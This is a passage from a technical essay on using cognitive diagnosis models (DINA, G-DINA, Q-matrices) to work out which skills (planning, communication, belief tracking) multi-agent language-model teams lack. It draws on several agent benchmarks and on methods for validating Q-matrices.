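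The formula is not exact for every K, however. Besides the K single-skill tasks, the test needs some number m of extra tasks. Each skill's column in the extra rows must contain at least two ones, to satisfy repetition, and must differ from every other skill's column. There are 2^m − m − 1 such columns, so the true minimum is K + m, where m is the smallest number for which

2^m − m − 1 ≥ K

| Skills | Published formula | Exact minimum |
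|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 14 | 13 |

An engineer who wanted to know separately whether each of three agents can plan, communicate and track beliefs would have nine skills to test. Three extra tasks allow only four suitable columns, but four allow eleven, so 13 tasks are enough. The harder requirement is that nine of these must be single-skill tasks, such as one that depends on the searcher's planning and on nothing else about any agent. The theorem also assumes that all 512 combinations of the nine skills occur among the configurations.

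If some profiles cannot occur, the analyst may need fewer single-skill tasks. Suppose that no configuration tracks beliefs well unless it also communicates well. Six profiles remain, and Schedule, Relay and Reprice can separate them without Update. But the analyst has to justify this assumption on other grounds, because they cannot detect a team that tracks beliefs well but communicates badly without a task like Update.

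An evaluator can also get more information from each task by scoring its steps. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (Lin and Xu, 2023) extends the theory to results with more than two levels. In one of its two models, each step has its own row in the Q-matrix and its own slip and guess rates. An evaluator could score Hall on whether the plan includes a date check, then whether the closure notice reaches the writer, and then whether the writer uses it. In this model, a run that fails at one step provides no evidence about the later steps.

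Gu and Xu also proved that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient to recover an unknown Q-matrix and the other parameters from the results. They checked this by fitting all 121 possible Q-matrices for five tasks and two skills to data from 100,000 simulated respondents. The true Q-matrix fitted best when it met the conditions, but other matrices fitted better in three examples where it violated them badly. Even when the conditions are met, the recovered columns are unlabeled, so a person still has to decide which one represents planning.

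### When weaker conditions are enough

The conditions above guarantee identifiability for all parameter values. *Generic* identifiability is weaker and allows exceptions, as long as parameters drawn at random have zero probability of being one of them.

Two single-skill tasks for each skill can be enough in this sense. With two skills and four such tasks, the only exceptions under DINA are populations in which the skills are statistically independent:

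(share with neither) × (share with both) = (share with only A) × (share with only B)

If the skills are correlated, results on the B tasks provide some evidence about A, which partly makes up for the missing third A task. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) proves a similar result for a related version of DINA. This effect may well help in diagnosing agent teams, since their skills are probably correlated.

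Parameters are also harder to estimate when a population is close to an exception. Gu and Xu drew 100 random sets of parameters for the four-task design and simulated up to 100,000 respondents for each. The errors generally shrank as the samples grew, but much more slowly for populations in which the skills were nearly independent. Some designs with two tasks per skill fail even when the skills are dependent. If one of the two tasks that require communication requires only that skill and the other requires all the skills, as with Relay and Hall, the model is not even generically identifiable.

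For general models such as G-DINA, Gu and Xu found conditions for generic identifiability that do not require any single-skill tasks. With three skills, the conditions are met if there are two separate groups of three tasks, each skill can be matched to a different task that requires it within each group, and the remaining tasks together require every skill. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Gu and Xu show that two tasks for a skill can be enough if the Q-matrix is known, though they recommend at least three.

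Seven full-team tasks satisfy these conditions. In G-DINA, incomplete profiles can have different pass rates, so with enough data the analyst could recover eight groups of configurations, along with each group's size and its pass rate on each task.

The analyst would not know which group lacks which skill. The group with the highest pass rate on every task must have all three skills, but the Q-matrix does not distinguish the other seven, which leaves 5,040 ways to assign the remaining profiles to them. Assuming that an extra skill never lowers a pass rate would rule out many of these, but at least six would remain, because the three skills have identical columns and the analyst can swap their names. The analyst might learn that 13 percent of configurations pass Hall 40 percent of the time, but not whether those configurations need a better planner or better belief tracking.

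Adding Schedule, Relay and Update would show which skills each group has, since a group that usually passes Relay can communicate. But relying on full-team tasks has another weakness. Gu and Xu point out that the rare exceptions for a general model can include every case in which DINA is true. Those cases are a negligible share of all possible parameter values, but they are quite plausible for a team whose work fails whenever any step fails. If the tasks follow DINA, seven of the eight groups have the same pass rates, so full-team tasks cannot separate them.

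Adding Hall to the six-task design makes it safer. The three single-skill tasks form one group, the three two-skill tasks form another, and Hall is left over. These seven tasks meet the conditions for G-DINA and the stricter ones for DINA, and the single-skill tasks fix the meaning of each column.

### Recovering the parameters and diagnosing one team

Identifiability concerns the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of the population with each skill profile. An analyst could know all of these exactly and still misdiagnose a particular team. Gu and Xu note that with a fixed number of tasks, testing more respondents never makes the individual profiles certain, even when the slip and guess rates are known. Certainty about those profiles would require the number of tasks to keep growing.

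Suppose that all eight profiles are equally common and each configuration attempts each task in the six-task design once. If the slip and guess rates are both known to be 0.2, the best possible rule identifies the complete profile only 56 percent of the time. With rates of 0.1, it does so 77 percent of the time. Testing more configurations would not improve either figure, because each configuration would still have only six results.

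An evaluator who already knows the slip and guess rates needs fewer tasks to estimate the shares. Gu and Xu prove that the shares are then identifiable whenever each profile has its own pattern of ideal responses. Three single-skill tasks are enough to ensure this. Repetition and distinctness are needed only because the evaluator usually has to estimate the slip and guess rates from the same data.

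Agent evaluators can also repeat a task. Three runs of Relay can replace three communication tasks if every configuration with the communication skill has the same chance of passing, and every configuration without it has the same lower chance. If some configurations fail Relay every time because they misread its instructions, repeated runs measure their ability to do Relay rather than their ability to communicate. Repeating Hall does not help separate the incomplete profiles under DINA, because each run only adds another row of three ones.

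## Building tasks that isolate one skill

The six-task design needs tasks that require only one or two of the three skills, but realistic team tasks such as Hall usually require all of them. An evaluator can write a separate small task for each skill, called a *probe* here. Schedule, Relay and Update are probes. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the team task but give the team something it would otherwise have to produce, such as a correct plan. The team then no longer needs the skill for producing it, so that skill's entry in the task's Q-matrix row changes from 1 to 0.

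A probe is easy to run and score, but its diagnosis applies to Hall only if both tasks require the same skill. Supplying an ingredient avoids that assumption because the team still does the real task, though the ingredient may change the task in other ways.

### The hall task with parts supplied

For Hall, the evaluator could supply any of three ingredients:

- A plan: a correct list of the checks to make, including the date check, replaces the planner's own.
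- Delivery: a program copies every fact that any agent finds to all the other agents.
- A fact sheet: just before an agent acts, a program shows it the latest version of every fact it has already received.

The fact sheet must leave out anything the agent has not received. If it listed the closure of Hall A even when the searcher had not passed on the notice, it would also replace the team's communication, and the row would lose two ones instead of one.

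| Version of Hall | Planning | Communication | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fact sheet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan and delivery | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan and fact sheet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery and fact sheet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first seven rows are the six-task design plus Hall, so versions of a single task can meet the conditions for both DINA and G-DINA. The last version requires none of the listed skills, so every configuration should pass it apart from slips. If some configurations keep failing it, the Q-matrix lacks a column for a skill the task requires, perhaps web search or arithmetic.

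Luck aside, a team that lacks only communication passes every version with delivery and fails any version without it that requires communication. A team that lacks both communication and belief tracking passes only when it gets both delivery and the fact sheet, so an engineer who tried one ingredient at a time would see no improvement.

The fact sheet is the weakest of the three ingredients, because an agent can read that Hall A is closed and still recommend it. In a stronger version, the program would reject any answer that contradicts the agent's sheet and prompt the agent for another. If a configuration improves only with the stronger version, its agents have the current facts but do not act on them, the belief-action gap that Goel and colleagues measured in Overcooked.

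Versions of one task also share web pages and wording, so their results are not independent. The evaluator therefore needs many hall problems, each in several versions. The agent team attempts each version from the start, unlike in a replay, which repeats one failed run with a single step changed.

### Probes for planning and for understanding a partner

Early tests of coordination used multiple-choice questions. For *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) picked 66 situations from four cooperative games and wrote three questions about each, 198 in all. One question is about the state or rules of the game, one is about what the partner intends or needs, and one is about the best next action. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, answered more than 80 percent of the questions about the game correctly, but no model reached 40 percent on the questions about the next action.

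The low score does not measure planning alone, because a model has to understand the situation and anticipate its partner before it can plan the best action. But the three questions share a situation, so if a model answers the other two correctly and misses the one about the next action, planning is the most likely cause.

Agashe and colleagues also had models play the games. Scores on questions about the game correlated with success in Overcooked, where players can see everything. In Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own, success also correlated with scores on questions about the partner. But these correlations are based on only four models, so they would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A small experiment is more persuasive: GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 out of 25 in Hanabi when it had to interpret its partner's behaviour before choosing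 a move, compared with 10.3 without that step.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have shown the same gap between describing a partner and acting on the description. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites EnactToM, a 2026 benchmark on which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0 percent on the hardest tasks that required using them. Asking a model what its partner believes may therefore test only part of belief tracking, because it doesn't show whether the model can use the answer.

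In June 2026, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of planning probes, with 4,209 cases from 22 fields. Each case gives one model a request and a list of tools, and a language model then judges the plan. There are no teammates, so a communication failure cannot lower the score. In 1,109 cases, the model writes the whole plan in advance. In another 900, it sees a half-finished job with the results so far and chooses the next one to three actions. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool or make the request impossible.

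The two main formats can give opposite diagnoses. GPT-4o was right in 57.6 percent of the next-action cases but wrote a correct whole plan in only 19.5 percent, while GPT-5 scored 77.4 and 74.5 percent. An evaluator who tested planning with next actions might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o can plan a job from start to finish. Adding irrelevant tools cut GPT-5's share of correct whole plans from 77.3 to 55.4 percent on a matched set of cases. A planning probe for the hall team should therefore ask for a whole plan and offer about as many tools as the team will have.

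A model that can plan may still fail to notice when no plan can work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72 percent of requests with contradictory conditions, but only 16 percent of requests that needed a tool Sun and colleagues had removed. If no hall in the invented task met every condition, the task would also test whether a model notices that the request is impossible.

### Supplying communication to a team

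Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, came closer to the supplied-ingredient design. They built 100 tasks in an online role-playing game for teams of 3 to 20 agents. In one, a lumberjack has to pass logs to a woodworker, who makes sticks that a wizard needs for a staff. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and learns the rest through chat. With all agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers compared the ordinary team with five baselines:

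| Condition | Tasks solved | Average chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% | 8.3 |
| No chat, plan written by humans | 17.6% | 0 |
| No chat | 22.9% | 0 |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% | 11.0 |
| "Oracle communication" | 60.0% | 7.9 |

Shu and colleagues treat oracle communication as an upper bound on communication quality, and conclude from the remaining 40 percent of failures that much of the difficulty lies in long-term planning and resource allocation. But the oracle condition may also improve the plan, because one agent sees all the messages and coordinates the team. It also falls short of perfect communication, because the coordinator sees only what the others send. If the lumberjack never mentions that the logs are ready, the coordinator does not learn it from the messages. The condition's Q-matrix row is therefore uncertain.

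The size of the gain is uncertain too. Success rates of 5.7, 22.9 and 28.6 percent match 2, 8 and 10 successes in 35 tasks, but they can't come from single runs of 100 tasks, which give whole percentages. Shu and colleagues used a set of 35 tasks for other experiments, and the ordinary team solved 54.3 percent of it in each of three runs. If the oracle condition used the same 35 tasks, the gain was two tasks, from 19 solved to 21.

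Removing a demand does not always make a task easier, as the lone agent shows. It has nobody to communicate with, but it gets only one action per round, while a team gets one for each member. It probably ran out of time on tasks that a team could divide. To remove only the need to communicate, an evaluator would have to give the lone agent as many actions per round as the team.

The documents that explain recipes, monsters and resource locations had a larger effect than the oracle. Without them, the ordinary team's success rate on the 35 tasks fell from 54.3 to 29.4 percent. Knowledge of the game is not one of the three skills, so a diagnosis of these teams would need either a fourth column for it or to ensure that every team gets the documents.

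Communication and belief tracking were also hard to separate in the chat logs. Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages into six types. The largest type, with 23 messages, was stale or redundant messages, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. The researchers suspect that the senders were mistaken about what their teammates were doing. If so, many of these communication faults would count as results of belief errors under the definitions used here, and a fact sheet might reduce them more than extra messages would.

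### Taking a reliable colleague away

An evaluator can also start with a task in which communication works, then disrupt the communication in a controlled way. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with UNCOBENCH, a set of 1,000 decision problems, each in four versions. The model being tested has to question several colleagues, played by another language model, who each hold part of the evidence. In one problem, a mining company wants a director with at least 12 years of underground experience and a background clearance from March 2026.

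In the reliable version, every colleague gives the right answer. Each of the other versions changes the first response of one colleague:

- Misaligned: the colleague reports the April clearance, which the candidate failed, instead of the March one.
- Incomplete: the colleague says the candidate has between 5 and 30 years of experience, when the exact figure is 17.
- Missed: the colleague does not respond.

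The correct answer stays the same in all four versions, and the tested model can always recover the missing evidence by asking again. The table shows the share of correct answers, in percent, for four of the 13 models:

| Model | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
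| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |

The four models seem to perform about equally well when their colleagues are reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always recovers from a missing reply but often accepts evidence about the wrong month, and Muse-Glimmer has trouble with both. In the misaligned version, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up in 46.6 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8 percent.

The misaligned version does not fit neatly into the three-skill Q-matrix. A model that accepts the April clearance has failed to check whether the colleague's reply answered its question. This is not a belief error under the working definition, because the model has not yet received the fact that corrects its view. Spoiling the reply therefore makes the task test checking as well, which the reliable version hardly does.

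Huang and colleagues then supplied help in stages to six of the models. After the faulty response, the model received no hint, a hint that some response needed attention, the name of the colleague concerned, a description of the fault, or an instruction for repairing it. Each hint includes the information in the ones before it. They also listed the abilities that each hint leaves to the model, which translate into Q-matrix rows:

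| Hint | Notice a fault | Locate it | Diagnose it | Choose a repair | Carry it out and use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fault exists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Where it is | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What to do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the misaligned version, the instruction brought four of the six models close to their reliable scores. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below theirs, so they had trouble even when told exactly what to ask. In the incomplete version, the instruction brought all six close to their reliable scores. A general warning in the prompt that some colleagues might be unreliable had almost no effect, changing the accuracy of the four models tested by at most 2.2 percentage points in the four versions above.

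This ladder of hints cannot distinguish all 32 possible combinations of five abilities because, luck aside, it can produce only six patterns of results. A model that succeeds only once a hint describes the fault cannot diagnose it but can choose and carry out a repair. The results don't show whether the model would have noticed or located the fault by itself. To find out, an evaluator would need versions of the task that supply the later steps and leave the earlier ones to the model, such as one where the model only has to say whether any reply is faulty.

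UNCOBENCH also offers a way to check that the evaluator has given a task the right row. For every problem, a program confirmed that the full evidence allows only one answer, and that the answer becomes uncertain if any necessary colleague's evidence is missing. A language model then had to solve the problem three times when given all the evidence. For Hall, these checks would show that one agent with every fact can solve the task without communication, and that the closure notice is necessary when the facts are divided.

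### Lost in the format, never sent, or misused

A communication failure can have several causes even when the evaluator knows which agent held which fact. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (November 2026), Chu and Shen separated three: the message format cannot carry the necessary information, the sender leaves it out, or the receiver misuses it. They used artificial problems for which they could calculate the exact probability of each answer.

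The first cause would make even perfect agents fail. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one the company delivered, and all combinations are equally likely. If each agent may report only its own estimate of the chance that the connectors match, both will always report 50 percent. Neither agent has made a mistake, but their reports contain no useful information.

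Chu and Shen measure this loss with the *log loss* of a prediction, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Let R*(Z) be the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve with information Z. The loss caused by the format is

Δ = R*(exact individual probabilities) − R*(all the underlying facts)

In the connector example, the best prediction from the reports is 50 percent, with a log loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. With the facts, the loss is 0, so Δ is 0.693. If the agents instead hold independent readings of the same machine, a simple formula can combine their probabilities without losing information, and Δ is 0.

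Across nine problems with different values of Δ, the calculation predicted to within 0.020 how much extra loss a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters would have from exchanging probabilities instead of facts. The comparison was less clear for the smaller Qwen 9B because it made errors in its own probabilities and in reading the facts.

To study what senders leave out, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual of yes-or-no entries and gave another agent the code to look up. Messages could total only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). When a program that didn't know the code sent as many entries as would fit, the team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the code asked first, it answered all 100 correctly. Asking first helped only because the entries took up too much space. With a compact notation, all entries of the smaller manuals fitted into one message, and both methods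 answered every case correctly in a sample of 50.

Message records then showed whether the required facts had arrived. With Gemma, a smaller model, the code was missing in 32 of 50 exchanges. The answer was correct in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry arrived, so the failures came from sending. In another task, the 27-billion-parameter model made seven errors after a discussion, each time with a necessary fact missing. The same model answered all seven cases correctly when it had every fact. The researchers partly caused these errors by instructing the first speaker, which had three relevant facts, to send at most two.

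The receiver misused the information it was sent when the manual had 1,024 entries. The final agent received the complete manual in all 25 cases but answered only 22 correctly. When Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as many tokens for reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

These results are a reason to check the hall team's message format before diagnosing anything. If the searcher may send only a suitability score for each hall, the writer may be unable to tell from the score that a hall is closed, and improving either agent won't reliably fix that. The result with the large manual also points to a possible problem with the delivery ingredient. Copying every fact to every agent removes the need to choose what to send, but it gives the writer more to read, so a team could fail that version for a reason that doesn't arise in ordinary Hall.

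### Turning recorded failures into probes

Instead of inventing probes, an evaluator could extract them from real failures. Ishfaq and Melo tried this for beliefs about teammates, using failures that the MAST data label as misalignment between agents. To become a test question, a failure had to meet four criteria:

1. A teammate has an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge.
2. Another agent acts without properly taking it into account.
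3. The record contains enough evidence to identify a better action.
4. It is possible to write a reasonably clear question and answer.

They coded 242 failures, of which only 39 met all four:

| Verdict | Failures | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39 | Met all four criteria |
| Ambiguous | 21 | Several explanations fitted equally well, or something else contributed |
| Not convertible | 146 | Many records consisted largely of repeated prompts or circular exchanges |
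| Structural mismatch | 36 | No teammate had relevant knowledge or intentions |

They had already excluded another 258 failures from a system in which the "teammate" only executed code. They could not isolate the belief error in any of the 13 failures they classified from ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents. In one, the user asked for a command-line program and the programmer built a graphical interface, but the system's own settings had called for a graphical interface.

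The 39 clean cases are a narrow sample, since 28 of them come from one combination of software and model, MetaGPT with GPT-4o. Two coders agreed on 17 of 18 trial cases, but eight of those came from the system that only executed code and were easy to reject. The low yield does not mean that belief errors are rare, since one that coincides with a bad setting is still a belief error, though it makes a poor probe. Writing problems from scratch had a higher yield. Huang and colleagues kept 1,000 of 1,296 candidate problems for UNCOBENCH, or 77 percent, compared with 16 percent here.

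Even a clean case may require more than belief tracking. In one, an agent wrote the hour in a scheduling command as hours and minutes, but the command accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. A model that doesn't know this rule will fail the question even if it understands its teammate well. The scoring was also crude, because it counted the words shared by the model's answer and the reference answer. An untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters passed two of 28 further questions, and Ishfaq and Melo attribute both passes to similar phrasing.

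### Does a probe measure the skill the team uses?

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) found that agents can reason and write well individually and still fail as a team. Three directors each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks and send instructions to a builder, which sees only the board and the messages. *CRAFT* tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. The builder also received up to five moves that a program had checked against the target, so it only had to choose one.

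GPT-4o-mini also graded the directors' private reasoning, their individual messages, and whether each turn's messages together were enough to identify a correct move. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Directors | Private reasoning | Individual messages | Progress towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven proprietary models | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.387 |
| Eight open-weight models | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.525 |

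The individual grades were almost the same whether or not the builder then made a correct move, but the grade for the messages taken together was much lower when the builder didn't. Nath and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to block removals. Directors that made good use of what only they could see asked for more corrections, and three directors asking for different corrections could keep the builder busy removing blocks.

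The comparison between the two groups is not strong evidence that better communicators make worse teams. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Flash, was proprietary, and the proprietary group also included small models such as GPT-4o-mini. No human checked the grades. The joint grade's correlation with success is also unsurprising, because the grade measures whether the builder had enough information to make a correct move, and a turn succeeded if the move was correct.

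Still, the results are evidence against diagnosing a team by testing or grading each member separately. They are weaker evidence against Relay, because the whole configuration attempts it and either passes or fails. But Relay has one sender with one fact. If several agents in the real task send instructions to the same teammate, the probe should have several senders too. Otherwise, it will miss conflicts between messages that are each clear and correct.

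The best evidence for probes comes from planning. Sun and colleagues had three models write plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments and then carry them out. In a second condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan without revealing the solution, and the planning model revised it before acting. For GPT-4o in one environment, the share of correct plans rose from 61.5 to 84.5 percent, and the similarity of its actions to the reference solution rose from 79.2 to 83.3 percent. Execution improved for all three models in both environments, so the plan score measures something that affects execution. But execution improved much less than planning did, and the models worked alone rather than in teams.

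An evaluator could test the link for a team by combining the two designs. The evaluator runs communication probes, then runs Hall with and without delivery. If the probes measure the skill that Hall requires, delivery should help the configurations that failed the probes and make no difference to those that passed. Suppose all the configurations in the comparison have the other two skills, half of them can communicate in Hall, and the slip and guess rates are 0.1:

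| Gain in Hall's pass rate from delivery | Probes measure the same skill | Probes measure an unrelated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations that lack the probed skill | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Configurations that have it | 0 | 0.4 |

If the probes are irrelevant, each group contains as many teams that can communicate in Hall as teams that can't, so both groups gain equally. Real results would probably fall between the two columns. The comparison only works with teams that are good at planning and belief tracking, because a team that lacks either skill will fail Hall with or without delivery. None of the benchmarks described here includes this comparison.

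### Whether a supplied plan changes the other demands

In AgentWorld, a plan written by humans appeared to hurt teams without chat, which solved 22.9 percent of tasks without the plan and 17.6 percent with it. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed plan waited for steps that a teammate had not completed, whereas agents without one acted on what they could see. Under DINA, a plan that only removes a requirement cannot cause this drop, because a team that has every required skill still has them all when a 1 is changed to a 0. If the effect is real, the plan must have added a demand, such as recognising when the plan no longer fits the situation.

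The effect may not be real, because the two rates match 8 successes in 35 tasks and 6 in 34, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Shu and colleagues also tested the plan only with chat switched off, so the results don't show how it would affect a team that can report problems and ask for changes.

A supplied plan can also remove the need for skills other than planning. If the plan for Hall only lists the necessary checks, the searcher still has to decide whom to tell about a closure. Adding "report any closure to the writer at once" settles most of that decision, so the row is closer to (0, 0, 1) than to (0, 1, 1). An evaluator can check for this by running the team with each version of the plan. If a team with good belief tracking fails with the bare checklist and passes with the added instruction, the instruction has substituted for communication skill, and only the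 checklist version belongs in the table as "plan supplied".

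## Checking the Q-matrix against experts and data

Each row of a Q-matrix is a judgement about what a task requires, and evaluators can misjudge even tasks they built themselves, as the supplied plan for Hall showed. Other people can review the rows, and the results of many configurations provide evidence for or against them, but both checks miss some errors.

### Drafting the rows

Test developers usually ask subject experts to list the skills that each question requires. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, warn that experts often disagree about which skills a question requires and can overlook skills that have become automatic for them.

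Agreement between experts does not prove that the rows of a Q-matrix are right. Two research groups drew up Q-matrices for the Force Concept Inventory, a standard physics test with 30 questions, and differed on only three questions. A validation algorithm in *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* still suggested changes to at least nine questions on which the groups agreed. In all nine cases, it suggested adding skills.

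Developers can also ask test-takers to say what they are thinking as they work. The reading test in *Beyond retrofitting* was designed to test one skill per question. After studying students' think-aloud reports and consulting experts, the researchers added a seventh skill, search reading, and reassigned four questions to it. They also assigned a second skill to several other questions.

For an agent team, the run log can serve as a think-aloud report. But a log shows how one team solved the task, and other teams may not have to solve it the same way. If the searcher checks the calendar without instructions, the log of a successful run of Hall contains no planned date check, and a reader might conclude that the task doesn't require planning. Logs from several configurations, including some that failed, give a better idea of what the task requires.

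### What one wrong entry does

In a new task called Tour, the team must put visits to five halls in a workable order. Only the searcher can see the halls' opening hours, which never change. Tour requires planning and communication but not belief tracking.

Suppose that all eight skill profiles are equally common and that the true slip and guess rates are 0.1. The rest of the Q-matrix is correct, and the analyst has enough results from other tasks to know which configurations have which skills. The analyst then fits DINA with one of four rows for Tour. The table shows the error rates that each row produces, and the diagnosis of a new configuration that has so far passed Schedule and failed Tour:

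| Row used for Tour | Slip rate | Guess rate | Planning missing | Communication missing | Belief tracking missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and communication (correct) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Planning only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three skills | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Planning and belief tracking | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Omitting communication raises the slip rate, because half of the configurations that can plan cannot communicate and usually fail. The failure on Tour then provides no evidence about communication, so the probability that communication is missing stays at its starting value of 0.50. Adding belief tracking raises the guess rate, because teams with the profile (1, 1, 0) usually pass a task that supposedly requires a skill they lack. It also turns the failure into evidence that belief tracking is missing,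 although Tour does not require it. Replacing communication with belief tracking causes both sets of errors, and an engineer would probably repair the wrong skill.

Rupp and Templin found the same pattern in the error rates, but these rates only show which rows to examine. Unnecessary and missing skills need different checks. *Modification Indices for Diagnostic Classification Models* (2020) simulated a test with one error of each kind. A Wald test can identify the unnecessary skill because its estimated effects are not clearly different from zero. Finding the missing skill requires a modification index, which estimates how much adding an effect would improve the model's fit.

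### How much variance a row explains

A widely used check, which de la Torre and Chiu published in 2016, compares all possible rows for a task. It relies on the *G-DINA discrimination index*, which measures how much the pass rate varies between the groups that a row creates. The row for planning alone, for example, divides configurations into those that can plan and those that can't. The index for a candidate row q is

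GDI(q) = sum over groups of [share of configurations × (group's pass rate − overall pass rate)²]

The row with every skill creates the most groups and always has the highest index, because dividing groups further cannot reduce the variance between them. The analyst therefore divides each row's index by that maximum. The result is called the proportion of variance accounted for, or PVAF:

PVAF(q) = GDI(q) ÷ GDI(row with every skill)

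The tutorial page *12.4 Q-matrix validation using the PVAF method* describes the procedure. The analyst fits G-DINA with the draft Q-matrix, calculates the PVAF for every possible row of each task, and chooses the row with the fewest ones among those above 0.95.

In Tour, teams with both planning and communication pass 90 percent of the time, and all others pass 10 percent of the time. If all eight profiles are equally common, a quarter of the configurations have both skills and the overall pass rate is 0.3. The maximum variance is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12. If teams are grouped by planning alone, the pass rate is 0.5 with planning and 0.1 without it, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, or one third of the maximum.

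| Candidate row | Variance explained | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0 | 0 |
| Planning, or communication | 0.04 | 1/3 |
| Belief tracking with either planning or communication | 0.04 | 1/3 |
| Planning and communication | 0.12 | 1 |
| All three | 0.12 | 1 |

Two rows exceed the cutoff, and the row with fewer 1s is correct. With real data, the correct row's share of the variance falls below 1, because random errors in the estimated pass rates add variance that only the row with every skill fully captures. If the correct row's share is 0.94, it misses the 0.95 cutoff, and the method selects a row with a skill that the task does not need.

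The companion page *12.6 Q-matrix validation using the PVAF method* calls the cutoff somewhat arbitrary and notes that the index ignores estimation error. *Reconsidering cutoff points in the general method of empirical Q-matrix validation* concluded from simulations that no single cutoff is acceptable for all conditions. Some analysts use a lower one. For example, *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* marked a row for revision only if its share was below 0.8, as it was for two of the six tasks at the first time point.

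The index also depends on the draft Q-matrix it is supposed to check, because the analyst uses that draft to estimate which configurations have which skills. Several wrong rows can therefore make a correct row look wrong. *Improving Robustness in Q-Matrix Validation Using an Iterative and Dynamic Procedure* (Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that changes one row at a time, refitting the model and updating the cutoff before looking for the next change. In simulations where the draft contained many errors, this procedure did better 96.5 percent of the time.

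### The stepwise Wald and Hull methods

*An empirical Q-matrix validation method for the sequential generalized DINA model* (2020) introduced the stepwise Wald method, which builds a row one skill at a time. For Tour, the method might start with planning and test whether pass rates also depend on communication. Teams that can plan pass 90 percent of the time with communication and 10 percent without it, so the method adds communication. It then checks that planning is still necessary and tests belief tracking, which it leaves out because belief tracking makes no difference to the pass rates. Unlike the discrimination index, a Wald test accounts for uncertainty in the estimated pass rates.

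The Hull method needs no cutoff. It takes the best row of each size and looks for the point where adding skills stops being worthwhile. Suppose random error has reduced the correct row's share of the variance to 0.94:

| Best row with | Pass rates to estimate | Share of the maximum | Gain per additional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 1 | 0 | – |
| One skill | 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Two skills | 4 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
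| Three skills | 8 | 1.00 | 0.015 |

The gain per additional pass rate is nearly the same for the first and second skills, but only a twentieth as large for the third. The Hull method therefore gives two skills, where the 0.95 cutoff would have given three. An analyst can make a similar judgement by eye with a *mesa plot*, a line chart of the shares in this table. *12.7 Modified PVAF approach and mesa plot* recommends the row at the edge of the plateau.

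*Balancing fit and parsimony to improve Q-matrix validation* compared the three methods in simulations. The Hull method was consistently the most accurate and the fastest, especially with the PVAF. The Wald method also did very well, while the discrimination index with a cutoff did poorly on tests with many skills. For a test with only three skills, the choice of method probably matters less than the mix of configurations.

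### When the data cannot reveal an error

Suppose that every configuration has either all three skills or none, and that Tour's pass rate is therefore 0.9 in one half of the configurations and 0.1 in the other. Any row with at least one skill, such as planning alone or belief tracking alone, separates these halves perfectly and explains all of the variance, so validation cannot detect a wrong one. Choosing the row with the fewest 1s would even do harm, because it would reduce the correct rows for Tour and Hall to a single skill, with nothing in the data to indicate which one.

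Real configurations will probably fall between this extreme and equally common profiles. If each skill is present in half of the configurations and a fraction *p* has both planning and communication, the share that the planning row explains for Tour is

PVAF(planning) = p ÷ (1 − p)

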